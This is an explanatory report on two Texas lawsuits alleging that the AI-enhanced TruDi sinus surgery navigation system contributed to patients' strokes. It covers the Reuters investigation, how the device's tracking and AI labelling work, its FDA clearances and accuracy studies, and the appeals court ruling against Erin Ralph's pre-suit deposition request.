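# The Texas lawsuits over the TruDi AI-assisted sinus surgery system

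## The two lawsuits and the investigation that reported them

Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough had strokes after sinus operations in Texas, Ralph in June 2022 and Fernihough in May 2023. Marc Dean operated on both. They say he was using the TruDi Navigation System, a device that shows a surgeon where an instrument is on a scan of the patient's head. Acclarent, the ear, nose and throat device company that sold TruDi, had announced in 2021 that its software now included artificial intelligence. Each patient has sued Acclarent and other companies, alleging that the AI contributed to her injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no credible evidence links TruDi or its AI to any injury. Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from a Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*,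 published on 9 February 2026, when both suits were still pending.

Ralph did not at first assume that the navigation system had caused her stroke. Before suing anyone, she asked a court for permission to question Acclarent under oath. Justice Brian Walker's appeals court opinion on that request, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024), lists the explanations she wanted to investigate. Dean might have been negligent, including in how he used the device. The doctor monitoring her nerve signals during the operation might have misread them or failed to pass them on. Or the device itself might have been defective, particularly because of its AI. For the AI to have played a part, TruDi must have given Dean wrong or unsafe guidance, the AI software must have contributed to the error, and Dean must have relied on that guidance.

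### The operation and the anatomy

Chronic sinusitis is a lasting inflammation of the sinuses, the air-filled hollows in the bones around the nose. Each sinus drains into the nose through a small opening, and when swelling closes that opening, mucus collects behind it. In a sinuplasty, the surgeon passes a thin tube carrying a deflated balloon through the nostril and into the opening. The surgeon inflates the balloon, which presses the surrounding bone and tissue outward, then deflates and removes it. The wider opening lets the sinus drain.

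The sphenoid sinuses are the deepest sinuses, sitting behind the nasal cavity near the centre of the skull. The carotid arteries, the two main arteries supplying the brain, run along their outer walls. The bone between sinus and artery is often less than a millimetre thick, and in some people it has gaps. An instrument that breaks through the outer wall can tear the artery. The patient may then bleed heavily, or a clot may form, travel to the brain and cause a stroke.

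Ralph alleges in her petition that surgery on her sphenoid sinus injured an artery, which led to a clot. Fernihough alleges that her carotid artery "blew" during the operation and that blood sprayed as far as an Acclarent representative who was watching. Reuters did not report which sinus Dean was treating in her case.

A surgeon working this deep has few ways to check an instrument's position. An endoscope, a thin camera that goes in through the nostril, shows the opening of the sinus but not the tip of a tube that has already passed through it. In the cheek and forehead sinuses, a light at the tip will glow through the skin, but the sphenoid is too far back for that. Live X-ray works but exposes the patient and staff to radiation. Navigation marks the tip's position on a scan of the patient's head, so the surgeon can see on the screen how much room is left before the wall. If the marker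 is off by a few millimetres, the screen could show an instrument safely inside the sinus when it is touching the artery. Surgeons can still check the screen against the endoscope, the feel of the instrument and their own knowledge of the anatomy, so even if a plaintiff proves a navigation error, the question of the surgeon's own care remains.

### The parties

Ralph, a mother of four, had her operation at a hospital in Fort Worth. She sued Acclarent and other defendants in Dallas County District Court, a state court. Fernihough sued Acclarent and several manufacturers in the federal district court in Fort Worth. The cases therefore run separately, before different judges and under different rules of procedure.

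Dean was not a defendant in Ralph's suit as of 27 January 2025, when her lawyers asked the Dallas court to compel him to hand over evidence as a "nonparty". This comes from a docket entry cited in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026), part of a public catalogue of harms attributed to AI. Reuters found in Open Payments, a federal database of payments from companies to physicians, that Dean began consulting for Acclarent in 2014 and received more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. Integra told Reuters that Dean no longer consults on TruDi and that the payments since it bought Acclarent were for meals.

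Those consulting payments make Dean an awkward witness for both sides, because they give him a reason to defend the equipment when he also has a reason to blame it for his patient's stroke. Dean's lawyer told Reuters that he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

Acclarent belonged to Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson company, at the time of both operations. Morgan Lewis (2023), the law firm that advised Integra LifeSciences, announced on 13 December 2023 that Integra had agreed to buy Acclarent for $275 million in cash. Integra LifeSciences (2024) announced on 1 April 2024 that it had completed the purchase. Ralph had asked to question Acclarent more than seven months earlier, on 15 August 2023, according to Bishop in *AI Litigation Update*, a law firm's commentary on the case. TruDi has stayed on sale under the new owner. In its results for the fourth quarter of 2025,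 Integra listed TruDi's disposable instruments among the products behind growth in its ear, nose and throat business, while sales of sinuplasty balloons declined.

It is less clear who made TruDi than who owned Acclarent, the company that sold it. Acclarent says in court filings that it only distributed the system and did not design or manufacture it. Walker described the "Navigation Balloon Dilation System" in Ralph's operation as manufactured by Acclarent. This description is in the background to a ruling on whether Ralph could take testimony before suing, and the court did not need to decide who made what. The two statements may not conflict, because Ralph's petition mentioned the balloon system and the TruDi Navigation System as separate items.

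### What Reuters examined

The investigation covered AI in medical devices generally, with TruDi as its leading case. Reuters reviewed safety and legal records and interviewed doctors, nurses, scientists and regulators. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, listed 1,357 devices that use AI. Reuters found that the agency received at least 1,401 reports about products on that list between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of those reports, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

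Neither number measures harm done by AI. A device on the list can fail for reasons unrelated to its AI, and even a software fault may lie outside the AI. The FDA also cautions that reports often lack detail, that several may concern the same incident, and that nobody can assign blame from them alone. The count may also miss relevant reports, because the FDA does not claim that its list of AI devices is complete. The same cautions apply to the TruDi reports, including the at least 100 that Reuters counted from the period after Acclarent added the AI.

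The only lawsuits that Reuters described were Ralph's and Fernihough's. Two other companies' devices appeared in the article through FDA reports, and none of the reports on those two mentioned an injury to a patient:

- Sonio Detect is software that helps analyse prenatal ultrasound images. A report to the FDA alleged that it was labelling fetal structures wrongly. This is the source of the "misidentified body parts" in the article's full headline, which had nothing to do with surgery. The article's text dates the report to June 2025, although a caption to the same quotation has June 2022. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.
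- Medtronic's LINQ monitors are implants that record heart rhythm. At least 16 reports claimed that they had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 and found one abnormal event that its device had missed. It attributed some of the others to problems with the display of data.

Much of the rest of the article was about the FDA's capacity to review AI devices. Five current and former agency scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one specialist unit were laid off or chose to leave after the Trump administration began cutting staff in early 2025. A spokesperson for the health department, which includes the FDA, replied that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product. The cuts came too late to explain how TruDi's AI reached the market. Acclarent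 introduced it in 2021, and both operations had taken place by May 2023.

Reuters had less evidence for its reporting on the two suits than for its reporting on the FDA. It could not independently verify the allegations in either case. At a hearing, Ralph's lawyer argued from Dean's records that the surgeon had not realised he was close to the carotid artery. The reporters could not read those records because they are under a protective order, a court order that restricts who may see evidence. A protective order also covers the material that Fernihough submitted to support her claims. She alleges that Dean warned Acclarent of unresolved problems before it added the AI. Reuters could not establish whether he gave that warning, and Jeff Hopkins, the Acclarent president who allegedly received it, did not respond to a request for comment.

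On these points, the article therefore repeats the plaintiffs' account of evidence that outsiders have not seen. That account may prove accurate. Lawyers do draft complaints from documents, and the sealed material suggests that there is something to argue over. But a complaint presents only one side's case, and press coverage that repeats it adds no independent support.

### Later suits and the sequence of events

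News coverage since the Reuters investigation has not reported a third lawsuit over TruDi. On 9 June 2026, the AI Incident Database added a separate entry for Fernihough's operation, *Incident 1528* (2026), and its editors linked it to Ralph's case but to no other TruDi case. This is weak evidence that no third suit exists, because individual injury suits often attract no press. Only a search of state and federal dockets could settle the question.

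Law firms have begun looking for clients. In one advertisement, *Dealing With a Botched Sinus Surgery?*, Morgan & Morgan invites patients with complications to see whether they qualify. The page, which the firm says it last reviewed on 7 May 2026, has a section headed "TruDi Navigation System Lawsuit at a Glance". It gives no plaintiff, court or case number, and it describes what a defective system "could" or "may" have done, so it is evidence that the firm sees potential claims but not that anyone has filed one.

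On 11 February 2026, two days after the Reuters article, the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) that a federal judge in Fort Worth had asked the two sides in a product-liability and negligence suit to resolve a dispute over evidence without the court's intervention. The plaintiff claims that AI-guided surgical tools gravely injured her. Mealey's summary does not name the parties, but the suit is very probably Fernihough's, since the court and the subject match.

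| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 2018 | TruDi enters the market | Reuters |
| October 2021 | Acclarent publicly introduces TruDi's AI features | Reuters |
| 23 June 2022 | Dean operates on Ralph | AI Incident Database |
| 19 May 2023 | Dean operates on Fernihough | AI Incident Database |
| 15 August 2023 | Ralph asks a Texas court for testimony from Acclarent before suing | Bishop |
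| 13 December 2023 | Morgan Lewis announces Integra's agreement to buy Acclarent | Morgan Lewis |
| 1 April 2024 | Integra completes the purchase | Integra LifeSciences |
| 7 June 2024 | The Fort Worth appeals court rules against Ralph's request | Walker |
| 2024 (year taken from the case number, DC-24-08801) | Ralph sues in Dallas County | AI Incident Database |
| 27 January 2025 | Ralph asks the Dallas court to compel evidence from Dean | AI Incident Database |
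| 9 February 2026 | Reuters publishes its investigation, with both suits pending | AI Incident Database |
| 11 February 2026 | Mealey's reports the Fort Worth judge's request, probably in Fernihough's suit | Mealey's |

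## How TruDi tracks an instrument and what its AI software does

TruDi marks an instrument's position on the surgeon's screen by using magnetic sensors and matching the patient's head to a scan. The technical summaries in the FDA's files describe both without mentioning machine learning. Acclarent marketed TruDi as AI-powered, and the system's AI software labels anatomy and draws routes on the scan. AI could have contributed to Ralph's or Fernihough's stroke only if a label or route misled Dean, or if the AI software interfered with the tracking.

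### From the scan to the marker on the screen

Before the operation, the patient has a CT scan, a series of X-ray slices that a computer assembles into a three-dimensional image of the head. Staff load the scan onto TruDi's workstation, where the surgeon can mark places to reach or avoid. The image does not change when the surgeon removes tissue or widens an opening.

The next step, registration, matches positions on the patient's head to positions in the scan. Acclarent describes the equipment in its *TruDi Navigation System Instructions for Use* (2022), the manual for software version 2.3. The patient's head lies in the middle of an emitter pad, which produces a magnetic field. A patch on the forehead, the patient tracker, contains a magnetic sensor and serves as a reference point. Someone on the surgical team then traces the patient's face with a probe while the software records points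 along the skin. The software looks for the alignment in which those points best fit the face in the scan.

For a rigid object such as a skull, an alignment consists of a rotation, R, and a shift, t. Once the software has both, it can convert any position on the head, x, into a position on the scan, y:

y = Rx + t

Every later reading uses the same conversion, so an error in R or t misplaces the marker until someone repeats the registration. The misplacement caused by a rotation error grows with depth. In the 60 cadavers examined in *Endoscopic Sphenoid Sinus Anatomic Considerations*, the front wall of the sphenoid sinus was an average of 73 mm from the bony point at the base of the nose. If the alignment were perfect at that point but the rotation were off by one degree, the marker would be about 1.3 mm off at the front wall of the sphenoid.

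The surgeon can now navigate with instruments that each have a small sensor in the tip. The field from the emitter pad induces a current in the sensor, and because the field varies from place to place, the software can work out the sensor's position from that current. The software subtracts any head movement measured by the forehead tracker, applies the registration and shows the tip on three cross-sections of the scan at right angles to one another.

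Target registration error measures the system's accuracy as the distance between an instrument's true position and the position shown on the scan. Although the name mentions only registration, a measurement made during surgery also includes tracking errors. According to *Navigation accuracy after automatic- and hybrid-surface registration*, published clinical errors for navigation systems range from 0.5 to 2.77 mm, while surgery at the base of the skull requires an error of less than 1 mm. Acclarent specifies an accuracy within 2 mm for TruDi and warns surgeons to keep verifying the instrument's location by their usual clinical methods throughout the procedure.

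### TruSeg and TruPath

Acclarent (2021) announced the US launch of its AI software in a press release dated 30 September 2021. The Twitter post that Reuters reproduced followed in October. Acclarent (2022), a trade magazine announcement dated 19 January 2022, has nearly the same wording and the same quotations, so it describes the same launch. The software was therefore on sale about nine months before Ralph's operation and almost 20 months before Fernihough's. Those dates alone do not establish that Dean had the software installed or used it in either operation.

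One of the package's two features, TruSeg, segments scans, which means it divides them into labelled structures. Developers usually train such software on scans labelled by hand until it can label new ones. Acclarent gives the eyes and the brain as examples of what TruSeg labels. Each labelled structure can act as a beacon, so that the system alerts the surgeon when a tracked instrument comes close. Charles Ebert, a surgeon and Acclarent consultant, called such structures "anti-targets" in an interview with ENTtoday (2022) and said that surgeons can also place them by hand, for instance on an artery. Becker's Hospital Review's *J&J MedTech launches new sinus procedure tool at Mount Sinai* describes a powered instrument, a shaver blade, that also triggers the alerts near the brain or eyes.

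Acclarent's launch announcement does not mention the carotid artery. It names the eyes and brain only as examples of what TruSeg labels, so TruSeg may label the carotid as well. Whether it did so in the version Dean used is a basic question for both lawsuits, because a surgeon who expected a carotid alert that the software could not give would have a different complaint from one whose software drew the artery in the wrong place.

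TruPath calculates the shortest valid path that does not cross bone. The physician specifies the two points it connects, according to an Acclarent LinkedIn post quoted by Reuters. TruPath does not steer the instrument, and the surgeon can ignore the path.

It is unclear how much of TruPath is AI. Acclarent said the package used "a machine learning algorithm" but did not specify which of the two features used it. Labelling anatomy is a typical use of machine learning, but finding a shortest path does not require it. A conventional program can treat the scan as a grid, block every cell that contains bone and search the remaining cells for the shortest route. If TruPath works that way, an error in it would be an ordinary software error, even though Acclarent sold the feature as AI.

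The rule about bone also would not exclude a path through a gap in the bony wall beside the carotid artery, because that path would not cross bone. Acclarent's announcement does not define "valid", which may cover further restrictions that exclude such a path.

### What the FDA cleared

TruDi reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which the FDA grants when a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The applicant compares the two devices and submits test results, usually without a clinical trial. Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA files, has the documents for three versions of the system, beginning with *Acclarent ENT Navigation System (K173628)* (2018).

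| FDA clearance | Version | Mean error against a robot | Mean error in simulated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2018 | Acclarent ENT Navigation System | 0.55 mm | 0.63 mm |
| 30 January 2020 | TruDi V2 | 0.55 mm | 1.1 mm |
| 21 July 2023 | TruDi V3 | 0.55 mm | 1.2 mm |

For the robot test, engineers compared the positions the system calculated with those of a highly accurate robot. The simulated-use test covered the whole procedure, including registration, so it comes closer to what a surgeon experiences. The 2018 and 2020 versions were also tested on cadavers. None of the three clearances relied on patient data.

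Simulated-use error rose by about three-quarters between the 2018 system and V2, then barely changed between V2 and V3. The AI features cannot have caused the increase, because the FDA cleared V2 about 20 months before Acclarent launched them. The emitter pad had replaced a ring by V2, but the V2 summary does not give this as the reason for the increase.

The V3 summary in Innolitics' collection gives the accuracy specification as "2mm RMS". RMS, or root mean square, is a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors, not an upper limit. Three readings that are each off by 1 mm and a fourth that is off by 3.6 mm have an RMS error of 2 mm, so a system can meet this specification and still sometimes show an instrument more than 3 mm from its true position. A surgeon could reasonably have read the manual's "within 2 mm" as a limit.

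The FDA documents contain little about the AI. Acclarent's summary for V3 lists manual editing of segmentation and a three-dimensional view of the path to a target among the improvements over V2, but does not mention machine learning. It reports functional tests of the complete software but gives no figure for how often the labels are correct, so it can't be used to check Fernihough's allegation that Acclarent accepted a goal of 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

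The V3 clearance also came after both operations. When Dean operated, the clearance in force was V2's, from January 2020, and Innolitics' copy of the V2 summary describes a system without segmentation or path planning. The V3 summary compares V3 directly with V2. Acclarent may therefore have added TruSeg and TruPath without a new clearance for the system. FDA rules allow this if the change could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer makes the initial judgement. Alternatively, Acclarent might have obtained a separate clearance for the software.

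The documents suggest that machine learning does not help to register the patient or track the instrument's tip. The V2 summary gives the operating principle as electromagnetic triangulation and image registration, the same as for the 2018 system, which had no AI features. The V3 summary describes the underlying technology as unchanged. The table of contents in Acclarent's manual lists TruSeg and TruPath under planning, with registration and navigation as separate modes. These documents do not rule out a learned component that Acclarent did not describe, since a 510(k) summary is a short public document and does not include the code.

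### Four ways the guidance could be wrong

Registration can go wrong if the person tracing the face presses the skin out of shape or collects badly distributed points. The marker then moves smoothly with the instrument but sits in the wrong place, and the system may not sound an alarm. A surgeon can catch the error by touching a landmark visible through the endoscope and checking whether the marker lands on the same landmark in the scan. This check is harder once the tip of a balloon tube has passed out of sight into the sphenoid. Nothing in the FDA summaries suggests that AI could directly cause a registration error.

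The system can also show the tip in the wrong place after a good registration. Metal near the head, electrical noise and cautery tools can distort the magnetic field. Acclarent's manual describes some visible warnings. The green crosshairs turn yellow if there is mild interference outside the main working area, and the instrument disappears from the display if there is magnetic metal inside that area. If clearing the metal away does not help, the surgeon is supposed to stop navigating and continue with the endoscope alone. A software fault might produce no warning. The FDA record of a 2023 recall, for example, describes a mismatch between the true and displayed tip of a curette, a scraping instrument. AI could contribute to a wrong tip position only indirectly, for example if the update that added the AI introduced a bug into the tracking software.

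A wrong label is the most plausible AI error. If TruSeg draws a structure too small or in the wrong place, the marker is still correct, but the alert comes late or not at all. If TruSeg draws it too large, the surgeon gets false alarms and may start to ignore them. The original scan stays on the screen, so an attentive surgeon can check the label against the anatomy. Alerts also depend on the position of the tip, so a registration error can prevent one even when every label is right.

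If the path were wrong, the surgeon would see a line leading through the wrong passage or too close to something dangerous. The marker would still be correct, and the scan would show what lay along the route. The cause could be a machine-learning error, an ordinary programming error, a target the surgeon placed badly, or a change in swelling since the scan.

Ralph's lawyer has argued that Dean did not realise he was near the carotid artery. Any of these four errors could leave a surgeon unaware of that, as could misreading an accurate display. To connect the injury to AI, Ralph would need to show which error occurred. AI could most directly cause two of them, and in both, TruDi displays the instrument in the right place.

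### How accurate TruDi was in real operations

Surgeons in Houston measured TruDi's accuracy in patients between August and December 2022, after Ralph's operation and before Fernihough's. They used version 2.3, the version whose manual includes TruSeg and TruPath. Martin Citardi, the study's senior author, says in UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024) that navigation error is ideally below 1 mm, but that it seems to exceed 1.5 mm in real operations and some surgeons report more than 3 mm.

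The full results are in *Semi-Quantitative Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (Allen, Talmadge and Citardi, 2024). During 20 operations, the surgeon rested the tip of an instrument against bone 98 times and saved an image of the screen each time. A perfectly accurate system would show the tip touching the same bone in the scan, so any gap between them was a sign of error.

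The researchers measured the gap in two ways. A surgeon estimated it by eye from the saved images, using the instrument's known width for scale. The researchers also used TruDi's log to recreate each moment, placed a ball at the displayed tip and enlarged it in half-millimetre steps until it touched the nearest structure. They took the ball's radius as the error.

That error averaged 0.93 mm and ranged from 0.5 to 3 mm, and 80% of the readings were 1 mm or less. (This figure is unrelated to the 80% goal in Fernihough's complaint.) The surgeon's estimates by eye averaged slightly less, 0.84 mm, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the sphenoid, the sinus that matters most for the carotid, the average was 0.98 mm, and 77% of readings (about 17 of 22) were 1 mm or less. The other five or so were above Citardi's ideal.

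The average error was 0.81 mm when a senior surgeon did the registration and 1.5 mm when a trainee did. In the sphenoid, the averages were 0.81 and 1.8 mm, but there were so few trainee readings there that chance could explain the difference. Trainees collected more points on the face, 315 on average against 266, so their larger errors probably came from how they traced the face, not from too little data. Who registered Ralph and Fernihough, and how carefully, could therefore matter as much as anything in the software.

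These good results count against the idea that version 2.3 routinely misplaced instruments, but they are weaker evidence about rare failures. If TruDi had an error of more than 3 mm in one operation in ten, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing no such error in 20 operations. Allen and colleagues did not investigate the largest errors in their sample. They suggested magnetic field disturbances, human error and hardware failure as possible causes, and could not rule out faults in the registration algorithm.

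When the tip rests against a single wall, the measurement can miss an error along that wall because the gap stays the same, so the surgeon tried to touch two or three structures at once. The measurement can also overstate the error. TruDi tracks the centre of the tip, and the probe is 1.4 mm wide, so up to 0.7 mm of a measured gap could be the probe's own thickness. The study covered one hospital and did not test the AI features or compare versions with and without them.

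The study's use of TruDi's log may matter more to the lawsuits than the study's averages. According to Allen and colleagues, TruDi logs everything that happens on the system during a procedure, and the user can export the log afterwards. A log from either of Dean's operations, if one survives, might show where the marker was when the artery tore and whether anyone had switched on TruSeg or TruPath. Reading it would probably require the manufacturer's help, because the software that displays the logs is not on sale and the Houston team relied on engineers at Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company, for the data.

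### What a few millimetres mean beside the carotid artery

The margin for error in the sphenoid depends on the thickness of the bone between the sinus and the internal carotid artery. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Relationships of sphenoid sinus pneumatization with internal carotid artery characteristics*, measured the thinnest part of this bone on scans of patients about to have surgery through the sphenoid. Of 635 measurements, 103 (16%) were under 0.5 mm and another 211 were between 0.5 and 1 mm, so about half were 1 mm or less.

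Cadaver studies suggest even thinner bone. The literature review in *Internal Carotid Injury during Skull Base Surgery* reports that the wall is less than 0.5 mm thick in 88% of cases and has gaps in 4 to 22%. Estimates of how often gaps occur vary greatly with the method. The dissections in *Endoscopic Sphenoid Sinus Anatomic Considerations* found the carotid exposed in 24 of 120 sinuses (20%), while *Risky anatomical variations of sphenoid sinus and surrounding structures*, a study of 230 CT scans, found a rate of 0.4%. If the dissections are more accurate, a surgeon cannot rely on a CT scan to show a gap.

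Take a patient with 0.5 mm of bone over the artery, and suppose that TruDi shows the tip of the instrument 1 mm short of that bone. On the screen, 1.5 mm separates the tip from the far side of the bone, where the artery lies. If the true position is closer to the artery than the marker indicates, the error uses up that distance:

| Error towards the artery | True position of the tip |
|---|---|
| 0.93 mm, the Houston average | Just short of the bone |
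| 1.5 mm | At the far side of the bone |
| 2 mm | 0.5 mm beyond the bone |
| 3 mm | 1.5 mm beyond the bone |

This is the worst case, because it assumes that the whole error is toward the artery. An error in the opposite direction would make the surgeon too cautious. Even with a misplaced marker, the surgeon would have to push the instrument through bone, usually against some resistance, and Acclarent's manual warns never to advance a device against resistance of unknown cause. But where the bone has a gap, the surgeon may feel little resistance.

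The injuries alone cannot prove that TruDi malfunctioned, because an error of 1.5 mm is enough to hide contact with the artery in this example and is still within the accuracy that Acclarent specified.

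## Ralph v. Acclarent: from a blocked deposition to a lawsuit in Dallas

Ralph could not tell from her injury alone whether TruDi had malfunctioned, so she asked a Texas court to make Acclarent testify and hand over documents before she decided whether to sue. A trial judge granted her request. The appeals court in Fort Worth overturned that order on 7 June 2024 because Ralph had not justified questioning the company so early. The court did not decide whether the device was defective. Ralph later sued Acclarent and other defendants in Dallas County, and her case was still under way in February 2026.

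### The operation and the stroke

Dean operated on Ralph at a Fort Worth hospital on 23 June 2022. According to her lawsuit, he was using TruDi to confirm the position of his instruments inside her head. She alleges that the operation injured a carotid artery and that a blood clot followed.

Her stroke became apparent only after she had left the hospital, Reuters reported. She went back and spent five days in intensive care, according to a GoFundMe page that supporters set up for her recovery. Surgeons removed a section of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Swelling from a large stroke can raise the pressure inside a closed skull and damage parts of the brain that the stroke had spared.

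More than a year later, Ralph told a blog about stroke victims that she was still in therapy, had trouble walking without a brace and was trying to get her left arm working again. Each half of the brain controls the opposite side of the body and gets most of its blood from the carotid artery on its own side. Weakness on the left therefore fits an injury to the right carotid, although Reuters did not report which artery was involved.

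The delay in recognising the stroke is compatible with an injury during surgery. If an instrument tears through the wall of a carotid artery, heavy bleeding usually makes the damage obvious at once. A lesser injury may damage only the inner lining, where blood can then clot. A piece of the clot may break off hours or days later and travel to the brain. Ralph's account fits this lesser kind of injury, which would also explain how Dean could have finished the operation without noticing anything wrong. The account does not establish why an instrument or balloon damaged the artery, or whether the TruDi display was accurate at the time.

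### Asking for testimony before a lawsuit

In Texas, a person can normally demand evidence from the other side only after filing a lawsuit. Rule 202 of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure is an exception. It lets a person ask a court for permission to take a deposition (questioning a witness under oath outside a trial), either to obtain testimony for an expected lawsuit or to investigate a possible claim.

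A judge must allow the deposition "if, but only if" one of two conditions holds, as the Texas Court of Appeals (2025) noted in another case. Either the testimony may prevent a failure or delay of justice in an expected lawsuit, or the likely benefit of investigating a possible claim outweighs the burden and expense. The judge must make one of these findings explicitly. Under the version of the rule in the Texas Supreme Court's *Texas Rules of Civil Procedure* (2026), the order must also include any protections the judge considers necessary for the witness.

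Ralph filed her Rule 202 petition (No. 067-344578-23) on 15 August 2023 in the 67th District Court of Tarrant County, which includes Fort Worth. She wanted a representative of Acclarent to testify on the company's behalf, and she asked for a broad range of documents and data. She said she wanted to find out whether Dean's negligence, a mistake in monitoring her nerve signals, or a defective navigation device had caused her injuries.

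By the hearing, she already had evidence on the first two. Dean had given her a sworn written statement, and a representative of the neuromonitoring company had given a deposition. Her lawyer told the judge that neither had settled the cause. The lawyer said that Dean's records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery, and that the company's representative had indicated that "all seemed to be working properly".

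The neuromonitoring evidence may not rule out an artery injury during Ralph's surgery. Neuromonitoring uses electrodes to pick up signals from the patient's nerves and brain, and a change in those signals can be an early sign that part of the brain is short of blood. But if the clot reached Ralph's brain only after the operation, the signals could have stayed normal throughout surgery. Normal readings would then help to clear the doctor who was watching them, but they would not be evidence for or against the navigation system.

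Ralph's lawyer said that Ralph wanted Acclarent's testimony before suing because product-liability cases are expensive and slow, and she did not want to bring one unless she had to. In her petition, Ralph also said she wanted to investigate properly so that nobody could complain under Rule 13, which allows Texas judges to punish people who file groundless suits.

She was also running out of time. The lawyer said the limitations period for suing Acclarent would end on 21 June 2024. Texas generally allows two years for a personal injury claim. The second anniversary of the operation fell on a Sunday, so the lawyer may have used the Friday before it as the deadline.

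The lawyer also worried that once Ralph sued, Acclarent might move the case to federal court and immediately ask the judge to dismiss it. At that stage, a federal judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. The lawyer feared that Ralph's claim would fail because of preemption, the principle that federal law can override state law. With testimony and internal documents from Acclarent, Ralph could have written a more detailed complaint with a better chance of surviving.

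This was a sensible reason for wanting the evidence, but it also supported Acclarent's argument that Ralph was asking for the kind of discovery (the exchange of evidence between opponents) that belongs in a lawsuit. Someone planning how to defeat a motion to dismiss seems to be already preparing a case rather than still deciding whether to bring one.

### The trial judge's order and Acclarent's challenge

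Acclarent also objected that the petition lacked the detailed allegations Rule 202 requires, and that the document requests were too broad and went beyond what the rule permits. It argued that Ralph had already gathered enough information from Dean and the neuromonitoring company to decide whether to sue.

The trial judge sided with Ralph and ordered Acclarent to give the deposition by 1 June 2024 and to produce the documents. These included every report or communication between Acclarent and Dean that detailed any "misdirection or deviation" involving the AI while someone was using TruDi. Acclarent asked the judge to reconsider, but the judge refused after a second hearing.

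Acclarent could not appeal the order because Texas law gives no right to appeal orders of this kind. Instead, it asked the Fort Worth appeals court for mandamus, an order from a higher court directing a lower one to correct a clear error. Acclarent had to show that the trial judge's order was a clear abuse of discretion and that a later appeal could not adequately repair the damage. The second requirement was easy to meet, since no later ruling could undo testimony Acclarent had already given. The trial judge put the deposition order on hold while the appeals court considered the request.

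### Why the appeals court ruled for Acclarent

A panel of three justices decided the case, *In re Acclarent* (No. 02-24-00228-CV). Writing for the panel, Walker treated Ralph's request as one to investigate a possible claim, so Ralph had to meet the second condition, that the benefit of the deposition outweigh its burden. She had to explain in her petition why it did and then prove it, and Walker concluded that Ralph had done neither.

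Ralph's petition described the device's use and alleged failure, and referred to possible reports to the FDA and possible injuries to other patients. But it did not explain why she needed Acclarent's testimony before suing. On that question she offered eight general statements, including that the deposition was necessary to determine whether she had a claim, that there was no less intrusive way to get the information, and that Acclarent should be able to find it easily. Walker found that these statements merely repeated the language of the rule.

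The court had taken the same approach seven months earlier, in November 2023, when it directed another trial judge to cancel an order granting a Rule 202 petition from a business called Oil Patch Group (Sudderth, 2023, *In Re Kent Kaddatz v. the State of Texas*). Walker relied on that decision repeatedly. The justices were therefore applying their usual standard to Ralph, not a special one for medical devices or AI.

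Her main argument, that she wanted to know whether her claim was any good, was weak under that standard because any petitioner investigating a claim could make it. If this were enough, comparing benefit and burden would serve little purpose, and Walker cited a 2006 ruling involving Hewlett Packard that the benefit of finding out is not sufficient by itself. Other cases Walker cited suggest what might have helped. In one, an insurance company avoided having its employees questioned because the people asking had no evidence that the testimony was about to be lost. Proof that an important witness was seriously ill, for instance, would have given Ralph a reason to act before filing suit.

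Ralph's lawyer argued that Acclarent had to prove that the request would cause hardship. Walker disagreed, because the person asking for the deposition has to justify it. The lawyer also argued that concerns about burden made more sense when records were on paper, and suggested that a company specialising in AI could have its AI find the documents. Walker replied that the rule had not changed and that electronic discovery is not necessarily cheaper or quicker.

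Ralph also had a problem with proof. A Rule 202 petition must be verified, meaning that someone swears to its contents, as the Texas Court of Appeals (2013) noted. But Texas courts generally do not accept even a sworn petition as evidence that its contents are true. Ralph was left with the statements that Ralph's lawyer had made at the hearing and offered as testimony based on personal knowledge and experience. Acclarent did not object at the time, but the two sides later disagreed about whether they counted as evidence.

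Walker did not settle that disagreement, because the statements would have been insufficient either way. The lawyer had mostly repeated the petition and described Ralph's concerns about the deadline, preemption and a move to federal court. The approaching deadline was a better reason to file a lawsuit than to take a deposition, since a timely lawsuit would have protected Ralph's claim against Acclarent and given her access to ordinary discovery.

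### The offer to identify the AI supplier

To show that the device might be defective, Ralph's lawyer told the trial judge that surgeons and hospitals had complained since Acclarent added AI, and that there had been a voluntary recall. These were the lawyer's most specific statements, and they worked against Ralph. Walker took them as an admission that Ralph already had evidence of defects, which made a deposition to find out whether Ralph could sue seem less necessary.

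Ralph might have avoided this difficulty by identifying a fact that only Acclarent knew and explaining why she could not sue without it. The best candidate was the identity of the AI's supplier. If another company had designed the AI, she might need to sue that company too, and the deadline was close. Her lawyer told the trial judge that they were trying to find out whether Acclarent's engineers had redesigned the software, and who had made sure it was not making "predictive guesses about the anatomy of the sinuses".

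At the second hearing, Acclarent offered an affidavit that would name the AI supplier and address whether the FDA had approved the addition. Ralph's lawyer insisted on a deposition, arguing that without one the information would not be accurate and complete. Walker counted the offer against Ralph, noting that the lawyer gave no support for this argument.

The lawyer had a point that an affidavit would be less complete. In a deposition, Ralph could have followed up a vague answer and asked how the supplier had tested the software, whereas an affidavit would have contained only what Acclarent chose to include. But the affidavit would also have been sworn, and she could have learned from it whom to sue before the deadline. It might also have shown which clearance, if any, covered TruSeg and TruPath when Dean operated, which is unclear from the FDA's public summaries. The supplier's name became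 more important later, when Acclarent said in court filings that it had only distributed TruDi. For purposes of the ruling, the offer meant that Ralph could have obtained some of what she wanted without a deposition.

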